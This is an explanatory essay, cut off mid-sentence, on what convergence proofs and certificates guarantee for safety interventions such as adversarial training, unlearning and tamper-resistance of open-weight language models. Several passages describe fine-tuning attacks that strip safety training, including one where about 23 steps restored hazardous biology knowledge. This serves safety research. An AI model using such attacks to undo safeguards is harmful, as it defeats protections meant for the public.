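# What optimization convergence proofs assure about safety interventions on deep networks

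## What convergence theorems and certificates state

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a picture or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. The output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a computer changes them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. A safety intervention is a change developers make to a model's training, weights or use to prevent harmful behaviour. Some interventions help an image classifier withstand manipulated pictures. Others remove dangerous knowledge from a language model or steer its answers towards those that people prefer.

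Researchers often publish such a method together with a mathematical proof. Some of these proofs are convergence theorems, which show that the training procedure approaches a stated kind of point, usually within a bounded number of steps. Others are certificates, which show that one finished model has a certain property, for instance that no input change below a given size alters its answer. How much confidence in a model's behaviour either kind of proof justifies depends on its exact wording and assumptions, and understanding these requires some vocabulary from optimization theory.

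### Loss, gradient and stationary point

A loss function scores one output of the network against the desired output. The training objective f(θ) is the average loss over the examples, where θ stands for all the network's parameters. The simplest case is a classifier with two labels and a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, an example used in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026). The average loss over the training examples (the empirical risk) is then the share the classifier gets wrong. The average over all inputs that might turn up (the expected risk) is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input. Developers can compute only the empirical risk. They train on losses that vary gradually with θ, because an error count has no slope for the optimizer to follow.

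That slope is the gradient, ∇f(θ), a vector with one entry per parameter, which points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ∇f(θₜ)

The number γ is the step size, or learning rate. Averaging over a large data set at every step takes too much computation, so developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on a small random sample instead.

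Gradient descent stops moving wherever the gradient is zero. Such a place is a stationary point, and whether it is a good place to stop depends on the shape of f. A function is convex if its graph lies on or above each of its tangents:

f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ for all u and v,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Suppose v is a stationary point of a convex function. The last term vanishes, and f(u) ≥ f(v) for every u, so v is a global minimum. Fitting a straight line by least squares is a convex problem. Without convexity a stationary point may be a minimum only among its neighbours, a maximum, or a saddle, from which f falls in some directions and rises in others. Saddles are the lesser worry. Gradient descent from a random start, with small constant steps, avoids every saddle that has a direction of downward curvature with probability one, though Weissmann adds that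 this result puts no limit on the time an escape may take.

### The standard result without convexity

The usual substitute for convexity is smoothness. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v.

For a function with second derivatives, this bounds the curvature. Garrigos and Gower (2023) prove in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, then lies between −L and L. The largest eigenvalue at the current parameters is the sharpness of the loss. The next section covers the empirical question of whether real networks have a usable L.

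Smoothness alone is enough for a convergence theorem, and the proof is short. Start at v and walk in a straight line to u. After a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from its value at v by at most Ls‖u − v‖. Adding up the slope along the whole walk gives

f(u) ≤ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (L/2)‖u − v‖².

Now let u be the point that one step of gradient descent reaches from v = θₜ, so that u − v = −γ∇f(θₜ). Substituting gives the descent inequality:

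f(θₜ₊₁) ≤ f(θₜ) − γ(1 − γL/2)‖∇f(θₜ)‖².

With γ = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(θₜ)‖²/(2L). Add these decreases over T steps. On the side of the losses everything cancels except the first and the last, and the last cannot lie below f*, the lowest value that f can approach. Writing f₀ for the starting loss,

(1/(2L)) · (sum of the T squared gradient norms) ≤ f₀ − f*.

The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, and therefore

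smallest ‖∇f(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2L(f₀ − f*)/T.

If L = 1,000, the starting loss is 2 above the minimum, and training runs for 10,000 steps, the bound on the squared gradient is 2 × 1,000 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.4. At some point in the run, then, the gradient's length is at most about 0.63. One step cannot lower the loss by more than f₀ − f*, so the squared gradient is at most 4,000 before any training. The theorem's bound is that figure divided by the number of steps.

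The result concerns the point visited with the smallest gradient, which need not be the last. It does not give the loss at that point, and a gradient of length 0.63 can occur near the bottom of the landscape or on a high plateau. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) says that for arbitrary smooth functions, a near-stationary point is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". Gradient descent reaches a gradient of length ε in at most 2L(f₀ − f*)/ε² steps, and the paper proves that no algorithm, even a randomized one with access to all higher derivatives, improves on the order 1/ε² for every L-smooth function. In the example above, ε = 0.01 would take up to 40 million steps.

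Convergence proofs for non-convex losses guarantee only stationary points because no practical method can guarantee reaching the global minimum in general. The same paper cites an older result by Nemirovski and Yudin: the worst-case computation needed to come within ε of the global minimum of an L-smooth function of d variables grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power d. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 2 to the power d, and in a language model d runs to billions. Convexity reduces the computation needed even to find a stationary point, from the order of 1/ε² to roughly 1/ε (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II*).

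### Why the step size matters

The factor 1 − γL/2 in the descent inequality is positive only if γ is below 2/L. Beyond that limit the theorem is silent, and a loss with a single parameter x shows that the silence has a reason. Let f(x) = 50x². Its slope is 100x, so L = 100 and the limit is 0.02. One step of gradient descent gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · 100xₜ = (1 − 100γ)xₜ.

At γ = 0.01 the factor is 0, and one step reaches the minimum. At γ = 0.02 the factor is −1, so x alternates forever between 1 and −1 if it starts at 1. At γ = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, so each step overshoots further than the last. After 50 steps from x = 1, the parameter has reached about 117 and the loss has grown from 50 to about 689,000, even though the function is convex and has one minimum. A developer who wants to rely on the theorem needs to know L, or an upper bound on it, before choosing γ.

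Random sampling makes the guarantee much weaker. For SGD, Garrigos and Gower prove a bound on the smallest expected squared gradient that shrinks as 1/√T rather than 1/T. The calculation here uses the same numbers as before and assumes that each example's loss is also 1,000-smooth. It also assumes the most favourable case for sampling noise, in which one setting of the parameters minimizes the loss on every example. After 10,000 steps the bound is then about 57, compared with 0.4 for plain gradient descent. Reaching 0.4 would take about 200 million steps.

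### The PL condition

One assumption turns a small gradient into a low loss without requiring convexity. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, or PL condition, which holds if there is a constant μ > 0 such that

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*) for all θ.

Under this condition with μ = 1, the squared gradient of 0.4 puts the loss within 0.2 of its minimum. By the descent inequality, each step with γ = 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(θₜ)‖²/(2L). The condition makes this decrease at least μ/L times the excess of the loss over its minimum, so each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − μ/L. With L = 1,000 and μ = 1, an excess of 2 falls to at most about 0.00009 in 10,000 steps. Optimization theorists call this linear convergence.

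The function x² + 3 sin²(x) satisfies the condition although it is not convex. Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz each published the inequality in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt gave it its present name in 2016 and collected the objections to it in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026). They know of no simple test for whether a function satisfies it. The sum of two PL functions need not be PL, which is a problem for the many safety interventions that add a safety term to an ordinary loss. The constant μ can also be so small that the fast rate is of no practical use. With μ = 0.0001 in the example, 10,000 steps would remove about a thousandth of the excess.

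The most serious objection is that the condition makes every stationary point a global minimum. Standard neural network training objectives lack that property, so the condition cannot hold for them globally, but versions restricted to a region around the training path can hold. The first proofs required very wide networks that fit their data exactly and a squared-error loss. Karimi and colleagues report that later work has relaxed each of these requirements.

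### Four forms of safety problem

The theorems so far concern minimizing a single function, and some safety interventions have this form. Gradient-difference unlearning, for example, aims to remove knowledge from a trained model by minimizing the loss on material to keep minus a multiple of the loss on material to forget. The theorems assume that f* is finite, which needs checking here because the loss on the material to forget can grow without limit. If it does, f* is minus infinity and the bound 2L(f₀ − f*)/T excludes nothing. A bound that is true but too weak to exclude any outcome of interest is called vacuous.

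Other interventions minimize f(θ) subject to a constraint g(θ) ≤ c. Safe RLHF, a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to score high on helpfulness while keeping its average harmfulness score below a threshold. Because a solution must also satisfy the constraint, a stationary point of f is no longer the right target.

Adversarial training has a min-max form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

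minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an input, y its correct label, ℓ the loss and S the set of disturbances an attacker may add, for example all changes of at most a fixed amount per pixel. The maximization inside the brackets is the inner problem. It amounts to attacking the current network, and the outer minimization amounts to training against the attack. If the adversarial loss is small, no allowed attack fools the network, since the loss is small for every δ in S. That inference requires the true maximum, however, and for a deep network the inner problem is not concave, so gradient methods may stop at a lesser peak.

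In a bilevel problem the inner optimization has an objective of its own:

minimize over θ F(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) minimizes G(θ, φ) over φ.

F is the upper-level objective and G the lower-level one. TAR (tampering attack resistance), a method for language models with publicly released weights, has this structure. The lower level imitates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a harmful purpose, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. The upper level looks for starting weights from which such attacks fail. The gradient of the upper-level objective has to account for the way the attacker's solution shifts when θ changes:

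hypergradient = ∇F with respect to θ + (∂φ*/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇F with respect to φ.

Computing the second term exactly requires an exact φ*, which a simulated attack of a few dozen steps does not provide. A min-max problem is the special case where G = −F.

### Certificates

A certificate applies to a model whose weights are already fixed. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers a and b and answers "yes" if 3a + 4b is positive. For the input (2, 1), the score is 10. Changing the input by a distance r shifts the score by at most 5r, because the vector (3, 4) has length 5. No change shorter than 2 can therefore flip the answer, so the certified radius at this input is 2. Deep networks lack this simple geometry and need other formulas, which are covered in the section on image classifiers, but their certificates also guarantee that, for a specific model and input, no change shorter than the certified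 radius alters the answer.

The certificate holds however the weights were found, even if they came from a diverging run or a random number generator. A convergence theorem, by contrast, covers every loss function that meets its assumptions but no particular set of weights, and developers can cite it before training begins. Because it covers all these loss functions, it has no safety content of its own. The bound 2L(f₀ − f*)/T applies whether a developer is training a model to refuse dangerous requests or an attacker is training the refusals away. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, consider the attacker's case and try to make L so large that harmful fine-tuning becomes slow.

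Adversarial training does not provide a certificate, though it can appear to. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the resulting losses were similar. This is good evidence that stronger gradient-based attacks are hard to find, but the researchers concede that their search does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss.

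### Five premises between a theorem and a safe model

An argument from a convergence theorem to the claim "this model is safe" needs the following premises:

1. The training loss satisfies the assumptions of the theorem.
2. The developers ran the algorithm that the theorem analyses.
3. The run reached the guaranteed kind of point within its actual number of steps.
4. The objective is low at that point.
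5. A low objective means safe behaviour in use.

If any of them is false, the model may still be safe, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

Convergence proofs use their assumptions at specific steps. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) describes a common pattern in which the theorist picks a measure of success, bounds it by an algebraic expression, and then bounds that expression for the algorithm in question. Assumptions such as convexity or smoothness justify the inequalities in these steps. If the assumptions fail, the proof no longer holds, but the inequalities may still be true, because the assumptions are sufficient for them and may not be necessary. Researchers can measure the inequalities directly during a training run, which is a fairer test than asking whether a loss with billions of parameters is smooth everywhere.

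The algorithm analysed in a convergence proof is usually not the one that ran. Developers of large networks mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter according to past gradients. They typically choose these for speed, without close attention to convergence guarantees, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), a thesis largely about Adam, says that existing theory mostly does not cover how Adam behaves in practice. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that the few existing analyses for realistic non-convex training treat simplified algorithms, which ignore the division of a network into layers and derive their step sizes from an inaccurate model of smoothness. Rosati and colleagues likewise work out their rates for plain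 and accelerated gradient descent, while noting that practitioners mostly use SGD and Adam. They reason that the omitted methods have worse guaranteed rates that still depend on L. That is a sensible defence in a paper about slowing an attacker down, but it would not justify promising a developer that training will succeed.

In tests by Rosati and colleagues, attackers commonly fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters, for 20 to 510 steps. For a run of 100 steps, the example above gives a bound of 40 on the squared gradient, which is too large to guarantee a nearly stationary point. This is a worst-case bound, and real runs can progress far faster than it predicts. On one model from which developers had removed biological knowledge, about 23 steps raised accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 20% to 62%.

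Classical theory for non-convex problems typically guarantees only a stationary point, which may have a high loss. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the theory therefore cannot explain why SGD so regularly reaches a low loss. *Truth or backpropaganda?*, by Goldstein, Geiping and colleagues, proved that local minima with needlessly high loss are widespread in the landscapes of neural networks, while Rosati and colleagues cite work from random matrix theory by which bad minima are rare in deep networks. The two findings are compatible, since a landscape can contain many bad minima that training seldom meets. The dispute matters less for a single loss, because the developer can read off the final training loss, which is better evidence of a low objective than any of the theorems above. In a min-max problem the developer cannot rely on that reading alone, because it is only as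 good as the attack that produced it.

Optimization theory does not establish that a low objective leads to safe behaviour. Weissmann divides machine learning into three problems: whether the chosen class of models contains a good one, how to find it by training, and how it performs on unseen data. Convergence proofs address the second. A model can perform very well on fresh data of the usual kind and still behave dangerously. The standard example is the image classifiers that prompted adversarial training, which labelled ordinary pictures correctly and had low average loss but failed when a picture was changed too slightly for a person to notice. A certificate also needs a premise linking what it proves to safe behaviour, because the classifier with radius 2 is provably stable against small changes even at inputs it labels wrongly.

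## Whether convexity and smoothness hold in deep networks

Read literally, the usual assumptions about the training loss are false for nearly every deep network, and two weights are enough to see why. Suppose a network multiplies its input first by a and then by b, and a developer trains it to return the input 1 unchanged. With squared error the loss is

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The loss (ab − 1)² is zero at (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 halfway between them, at (0, 0). It is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. The PL condition also fails, because the gradient is zero at (0, 0) even though the loss is not at its minimum there. L-smoothness fails because the curvature has no upper limit. Along the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, the sharpness is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

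Real networks multiply the weights of successive layers in much the same way. *When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?* (2025) contains proofs for a model built on attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text. One shows that on a two-dimensional slice through the space of weights, the loss curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, so it is not convex. Another gives an example of training data for which the loss has a stationary point that is not a global minimum, so the PL condition does not hold in general.

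### Kinks and attention

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Suppose a network has one weight θ and the loss (ReLU(θ) − 1)². The slope is 0 for θ just below zero and about −2 just above. Between −0.001 and 0.001 the gradient changes by about 2 over a distance of 0.002, so the smoothness constant L would have to be about 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two points get closer together. This matters less in practice than it may appear to, because training seldom lands on a kink and averaging over many examples spreads the kinks out. Many language models instead use smooth activations such as GELU, though their weights still multiply one another.

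Dot-product self-attention has a similar defect with respect to its inputs, because it has no Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. (L-smoothness is this condition applied to the gradient.) In dot-product self-attention, the output at each position is a weighted average over all positions, with weights proportional to the exponentials of inner products. Suppose three positions hold the numbers 0, c and −c, and there are no learned weights. The first position's inner products are all zero, so its output gives each position weight 1/3 and equals 0. If the first number rises by a small amount h, its inner products with the other two become hc and −hc. The weight on c then grows, the weight on −c shrinks, and the output rises by about (2c² + 1)h/3. This is about 67 times the change in the input for c =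 10 and 6,667 times for c = 100, and it keeps growing with c, so no single K works for every c.

Language models normalize the vectors that enter an attention layer, which keeps them bounded, so a finite constant exists. It can still be very large, since it grows with the square of the bound and with the learned weights. Qi (2026) points out in *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* that for deep networks such constants often do not exist or are extremely large, and that the best step size under classical theory then approaches zero. Developers train successfully with far larger steps.

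### Testing the inequality instead of the assumption

Part of the standard proof for convex losses is true of any differentiable loss. Choose any fixed weights u, for example those at the end of an earlier training run. One step of gradient descent changes the squared distance to u by

‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² − ‖θₜ − u‖² = −2γ⟨∇f(θₜ), θₜ − u⟩ + γ²‖∇f(θₜ)‖².

Add this up over T steps. If the run starts at distance D from u and no gradient is longer than G, the result is

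average of ⟨∇f(θₜ), θₜ − u⟩ ≤ D²/(2γT) + γG²/2.

With D = 10, G = 1, γ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.1. The argument so far is only algebra. The proof uses convexity only once, to replace the inner product with a difference in loss through the inequality f(θₜ) − f(u) ≤ ⟨∇f(θₜ), θₜ − u⟩.

Tran and colleagues measured whether real training runs permit this replacement. Their convexity ratio is

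(sum over t of ⟨∇f(θₜ), θₜ − u⟩) / (sum over t of f(θₜ) − f(u)),

where u is the endpoint of a previous run. On a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. If it is some smaller positive number K, the proof still works with a bound 1/K times as large, so that the 0.1 above becomes 0.2 for K = 0.5 and 1 for K = 0.1. If the ratio is negative, this line of proof gives no bound on the loss.

Measuring the inequality therefore tests more than measuring convexity, because a run that violates the inequality also violates every assumption that implies it. If only convexity fails, a weaker assumption may still yield the same inequality.

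The researchers trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also trained two language models, BERT (110 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), for a million steps. They trained each model with AdamW and with SGD plus momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one. The table also reports the length of the gradient and a local test called the convexity gap. This test checks whether the loss at the weights one step earlier lies on or above the tangent at the current weights, as it always does for a convex loss.

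| Model and data | Convexity ratio | Between consecutive steps | Gradient length during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | above 0.5 | convex on average | falls |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | negative | non-convex throughout | rises |
| BERT, C4 | between 0.1 and 1 | alternates | falls with AdamW |
| GPT-2, the Pile | negative | convex on average | hardly falls |

Classical convex arguments therefore hold for CIFAR-10, and for BERT with a bound up to ten times worse, but not for ImageNet or GPT-2. The last column is relevant to non-convex theory, whose theorems guarantee a small gradient. On ImageNet the gradient instead grew during a successful run, while the loss kept falling.

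However, a negative ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio depends on the choice of u. In the network with two weights, gradient descent from (0.5, 0.5) moves toward the minimum at (1, 1). Measured against that minimum, the ratio at (0.5, 0.5) is about 1.33, which is consistent with a convex loss. Measured against the equally good minimum at (−1, −1), it is −4. Large networks have many equivalent minima, since exchanging two neurons in a layer together with their connections changes the weights but not the function. A run may therefore satisfy the convexity inequality with respect to its own endpoint but not another run's. The GPT-2 result does refute convexity, but the same inequality could still hold for a better-chosen u.

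The GPT-2 row also shows that local convexity implies little about the wider landscape. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The Hessian showed only slight non-convexity during training, and the loss always looked convex between two alternative updates from the same point. But earlier work it cites found large rises in loss along the straight line from an early point in training to the end.

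Slight negative curvature can matter over many steps. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found negative curvature in all their language-model runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on the approximation. Along a direction with negative eigenvalue −m, each step of size γ multiplies the displacement by 1 + γm, so the simulation diverges for every positive step size. With γ = 0.001 and m = 10, the displacement grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Real training from the same checkpoints stayed stable, which means the curvature changed along the way and the approximation was accurate only near the checkpoint. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity.

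### Smoothness and the edge of stability

Tran and colleagues measured smoothness by dividing the change in the gradient between consecutive steps by the distance moved, using the same batch of examples for both gradients. On an L-smooth loss, this ratio never exceeds L. The values stayed bounded in every experiment, but in many they lay between 10³ and 10⁶. The previous section's bound of 0.4 on the squared gradient used L = 1,000. With L = 10⁶ and everything else the same, the bound is 400 and the proof's step size is one millionth. For ResNet-18 with SGD, the researchers used an initial step size of 0.1, for which the descent inequality guarantees progress only if L is below 20.

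The measured values also depended on the step size. They rose whenever the schedule lowered it, and training was smoother and more stable when the researchers held it constant. A developer who follows the textbook and finds L before choosing γ may therefore find that the choice changes L.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when a network trains by gradient descent on the full data set with a constant step size γ, its sharpness usually climbs to about 2/γ and then oscillates around that value. In this regime, which they named the edge of stability, the loss rises on some steps but still falls over longer periods. According to a tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, sharpness rises to 2/γ even when the step size is small enough to satisfy the descent inequality at the start of training.

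When L = 2/γ, the factor 1 − γL/2 in the descent inequality is zero, so the inequality no longer guarantees that the loss decreases. When L is larger, the inequality allows the loss to rise. On a quadratic function, the loss would then grow without limit, as in the earlier example of f(x) = 50x² with γ = 0.021.

The two-weight network shows how training can recover from this. If r = ab − 1 is the error, one step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by exactly 1 − 4γ²r². Moderately large errors therefore shrink the imbalance, and on the curve ab = 1 a smaller imbalance means lower sharpness. With γ = 0.1, minima sharper than 20 are unstable. A run that starts at (4, 0.26) is close to a minimum with sharpness of about 32. The error more than doubles on each of the first few steps, and after seven steps the loss has grown from 0.0016 to about 33. The next step reduces it to 0.02,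 and the run then settles near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is about 4.8. The descent inequality gave no guarantee at the start, and a developer who stopped after seven steps would have concluded that training had failed.

Large networks usually show a milder version, in which small oscillations keep the sharpness near the threshold. Adam has its own threshold, which Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* for the Hessian after Adam's rescaling of each parameter. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, this threshold is about 38/γ, and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) lowers it slightly. Finding the eigenvalues of a large model's Hessian takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also used a measure that takes less. They searched for the smallest step size that would raise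 the loss on the next update, which took five or six evaluations of the loss, and divided 2 by that step size. This measure of curvature kept rising during the training of OLMo-2, a language model with seven billion parameters.

Cai and colleagues tested whether language models train at the edge in the strict sense. They removed the effect of negative curvature from their quadratic simulations and varied the step size. In one run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints showed a similarly sharp transition near 1.0. The models did not train at the edge when the step size was small enough, for instance after a schedule had lowered it, or when batches were below a critical size. The descent inequality may therefore be more accurate late in training, or in fine-tuning with small steps, than in the main phase of pre-training.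 All but one of the measurements described so far are from models trained from scratch, while safety interventions on language models mostly adjust a finished model.

In fine-tuning, the curvature of the pre-training loss matters as well as that of the fine-tuning loss. Kalra and colleagues measured how far a model can move along a fine-tuning update before its pre-training loss starts to rise. Steps beyond that limit improved performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was better when the steps stayed within it. A theorem about descent on the fine-tuning loss would have held or failed in the same way in both cases, because it has no term for the pre-training loss.

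### Updates that point uphill

Tran and colleagues tested the smoothness argument more directly with a quantity they call the update correlation,

⟨∇f(θₜ₊₁), θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩,

with the new gradient computed on a fresh batch. If it is negative, the direction of the last update still points downhill at the point where the update ended. The researchers argue that the usual analysis of smooth non-convex losses predicts negative values. They found negative averages on simple convex problems and positive averages in almost every deep-learning run. GPT-2 on the Pile was the exception, and its correlation became positive as well once they shuffled the data or used another data set.

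In plain gradient descent with γ at most 1/L, the gradient changes during one step by no more than its own length, so the new gradient cannot point against the old one and the update correlation cannot be positive. A positive value therefore shows that γ exceeded 1/L, but the loss may still have fallen. For example, with f(x) = 50x² again and γ = 0.015, a step from x = 1 overshoots the minimum and lands at −0.5, yet the loss falls from 50 to 12.5. The slope times the movement is −150 at the old point and +75 at the new one. For a quadratic, the change in loss is exactly the average of these two numbers, here −37.5.

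The descent inequality still covers this example, because 0.015 lies between 1/L = 0.01 and 2/L = 0.02. Tran and colleagues are right that proofs assuming steps of at most 1/L misdescribe these runs, but positive correlations alone do not refute the smoothness argument as a whole. The edge of stability is stronger evidence against it, because the guaranteed decrease there is zero. In *Exploring Gradient Oscillation in Deep Neural Network Training*, Morchdi, Zhou and colleagues found strong negative correlation between the gradients at adjacent steps, which supports the picture of a run bouncing between the walls of a valley. They attribute a significant part of the progress in training to these oscillating gradients.

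### Weaker assumptions

Theorists have responded by looking for assumptions that real losses come closer to meeting. The best known is (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient:

largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(θ)‖.

The exponential function is (L₀, L₁)-smooth with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1, although it is not L-smooth for any L. A safe step size under (L₀, L₁)-smoothness is on the order of 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(θ)‖), so the step size should be smaller where the gradient is larger. Practitioners already do something similar when they clip gradients, which means capping their norm.

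Even this condition fails globally for the network with two weights. The gradient is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the right-hand side is L₀, while the sharpness grows without limit along the curve. The condition can still hold along the path that training takes. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* proposes a version with separate constants for each layer and checks it on runs of NanoGPT, a small language model. The fitted formula followed the measured smoothness better than a single constant did, and the values differed substantially between layers. The resulting convergence theorems cover Muon and Scion, two recent optimizers that treat each layer's weights as a matrix. This is progress because the assumption is now closer to what has been observed in training. But the paper fits the constants to completed runs, and a guarantee for a new run requires constants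 that hold on a path the optimizer has not yet taken.

Qi goes further and allows almost any bound on the deviation from the tangent, including one with a constant offset that accommodates kinks. On a limited region, a wide class of training losses satisfies this assumption for suitable constants. But the theorem no longer guarantees that the gradient approaches zero, only that it reaches a level that depends on the offset. Choosing loose constants therefore makes the assumption easy to satisfy but the result uninformative.

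Tran and colleagues instead tested a modified algorithm that multiplies each update by a random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected change in loss then equals the expected inner product of the new gradient with the unscaled update. This follows from integration by parts and requires neither convexity nor smoothness. In the GPT-2 experiments, the two quantities stayed close when summed over the run. The accompanying theorems guarantee a weaker kind of stationary point, where gradients average to nearly zero over a small neighbourhood even if no individual gradient is small.

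### Convex theory that fits anyway

Convex theory has been notably successful with learning-rate schedules, which set how the step size changes during training. A common schedule for language models keeps the step size constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero, and the loss drops sharply during this final phase. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp et al., 2025) showed that a bound for convex, non-smooth functions has nearly the same shape as the real loss curves, including the drop.

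For example, the slope of f(x) = |x| is always 1 or −1, so gradient descent with step size γ = 0.1, starting at x = 0.05, jumps between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, and the loss stays at 0.05. Only a smaller step size lets the loss fall further. The term γG²/2 in the bound above expresses this effect as a floor proportional to the step size.

Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose step sizes as well as to explain curves. They noticeably improved the training of language models with 124 and 210 million parameters by transferring the best step size from one schedule to another and by working out how to extend a schedule for longer training. These models are about the size of the GPT-2 for which Tran and colleagues found a negative convexity ratio. A step in the convex proof fails for a particular reference point, but the final formula still tracks the loss. This is possible because a formula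 can be accurate for reasons other than those in its derivation. Confidence in it then comes from comparisons with real runs and extends about as far as those comparisons do. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) notes, for example, that most convergence analyses concentrate on the phase in which the step size falls. They give much less guidance about warm-up, the gradual increase at the start of training.

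Momentum often speeds up training, but standard smooth non-convex theory gives only a limited explanation of why. Kim and Yun's *Understanding Polyak's Momentum in Deep Learning May Require Rethinking Non-Convex Optimization* shows that, for several methods, the provable worst case with momentum can be worse than the provable guarantee without it, even when each version uses its best constant step size. A developer who chose an optimizer by these guarantees could therefore reject the one that is faster in practice.

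### The error in Adam's proof

Adam is the clearest case of a method that outlived its theorem. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2014, with a convergence proof for convex problems. Leaving momentum aside, Adam keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradients and divides the step by its square root:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², x ← x − γg/√v,

where g is the current gradient. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake in the proof. It took for granted that the effective step size γ/√v never increases. Once the average has forgotten a large gradient, however, v falls and the effective step grows.

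They also gave a convex problem on which Adam fails. In one version, x must stay between −1 and 1, and the gradients repeat in the cycle 3, −1, −1. Their sum is positive, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₂ = 0.1, v settles into a cycle of about 8.2, 1.7 and 1.1, so x moves by −1.05γ, +0.76γ and +0.97γ, a net change of +0.68γ per cycle. Adam shrinks the large, informative gradient more than the two small ones, so it drifts to x = 1, the worst point available.

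Practitioners normally set β₂ close to 1. At 0.999, v stays near its average of 3.7, the movements add up to about −0.52γ, and Adam moves in the right direction. Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. But that problem is constructed for those settings, and a developer can adjust the settings to the problem at hand. The researchers proposed a corrected variant, AMSGrad, which uses the largest v so far so that the effective step never grows, but developers mostly continued to use Adam.

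AdamW had a similar reception. According to slides from a tutorial at ICML (2026), another machine learning conference, reviewers rejected the paper three times. The final review noted that earlier versions had "a lack of theoretical justification", but described the improvement as well established because many other groups had confirmed it.

A method may thus still work when the theorem behind it rests on a false assumption or even a faulty proof, but nobody can cite that theorem as a reason to expect success. The mismatch can also do harm, as the cycle of three slopes shows. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* gives another case, in which training separate parts of a model independently can converge to the wrong point and leave an error on the original objective that more training does not remove.

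Developers trust Adam because they have watched it lower the loss on thousands of tasks. Unlearning methods and defences against fine-tuning seldom have a comparable record, and their training loss may fall even if the dangerous behaviour remains. When a convergence theorem for such a method rests on false assumptions, the main evidence for the method comes from direct tests of the finished model.

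## What reaching a stationary point says about an unlearned model

If a training loss meets every assumption of a non-convex convergence theorem, the theorem guarantees a small gradient, but the developer still has to work out what a small gradient implies about the model. Unlearning is a good test case because its goal is easy to state. The developer wants to remove the influence of some of the training data, called the forget set. The remaining data, or a sample of it, is the retain set. The ideal result is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training again from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so developers adjust the existing weights instead.

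Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) propose such a method in *BLUR*, short for Bi-Level UnleaRning, and prove a convergence theorem for it. They argue that forgetting should take priority, because a failure to remove private or dangerous material is unacceptable. The usual approach minimizes a weighted sum of a forget loss f and a retain loss r, which does not secure this priority. When they trained on such a sum, the gradients of f and r conflicted at most steps. BLUR instead poses a bilevel problem:

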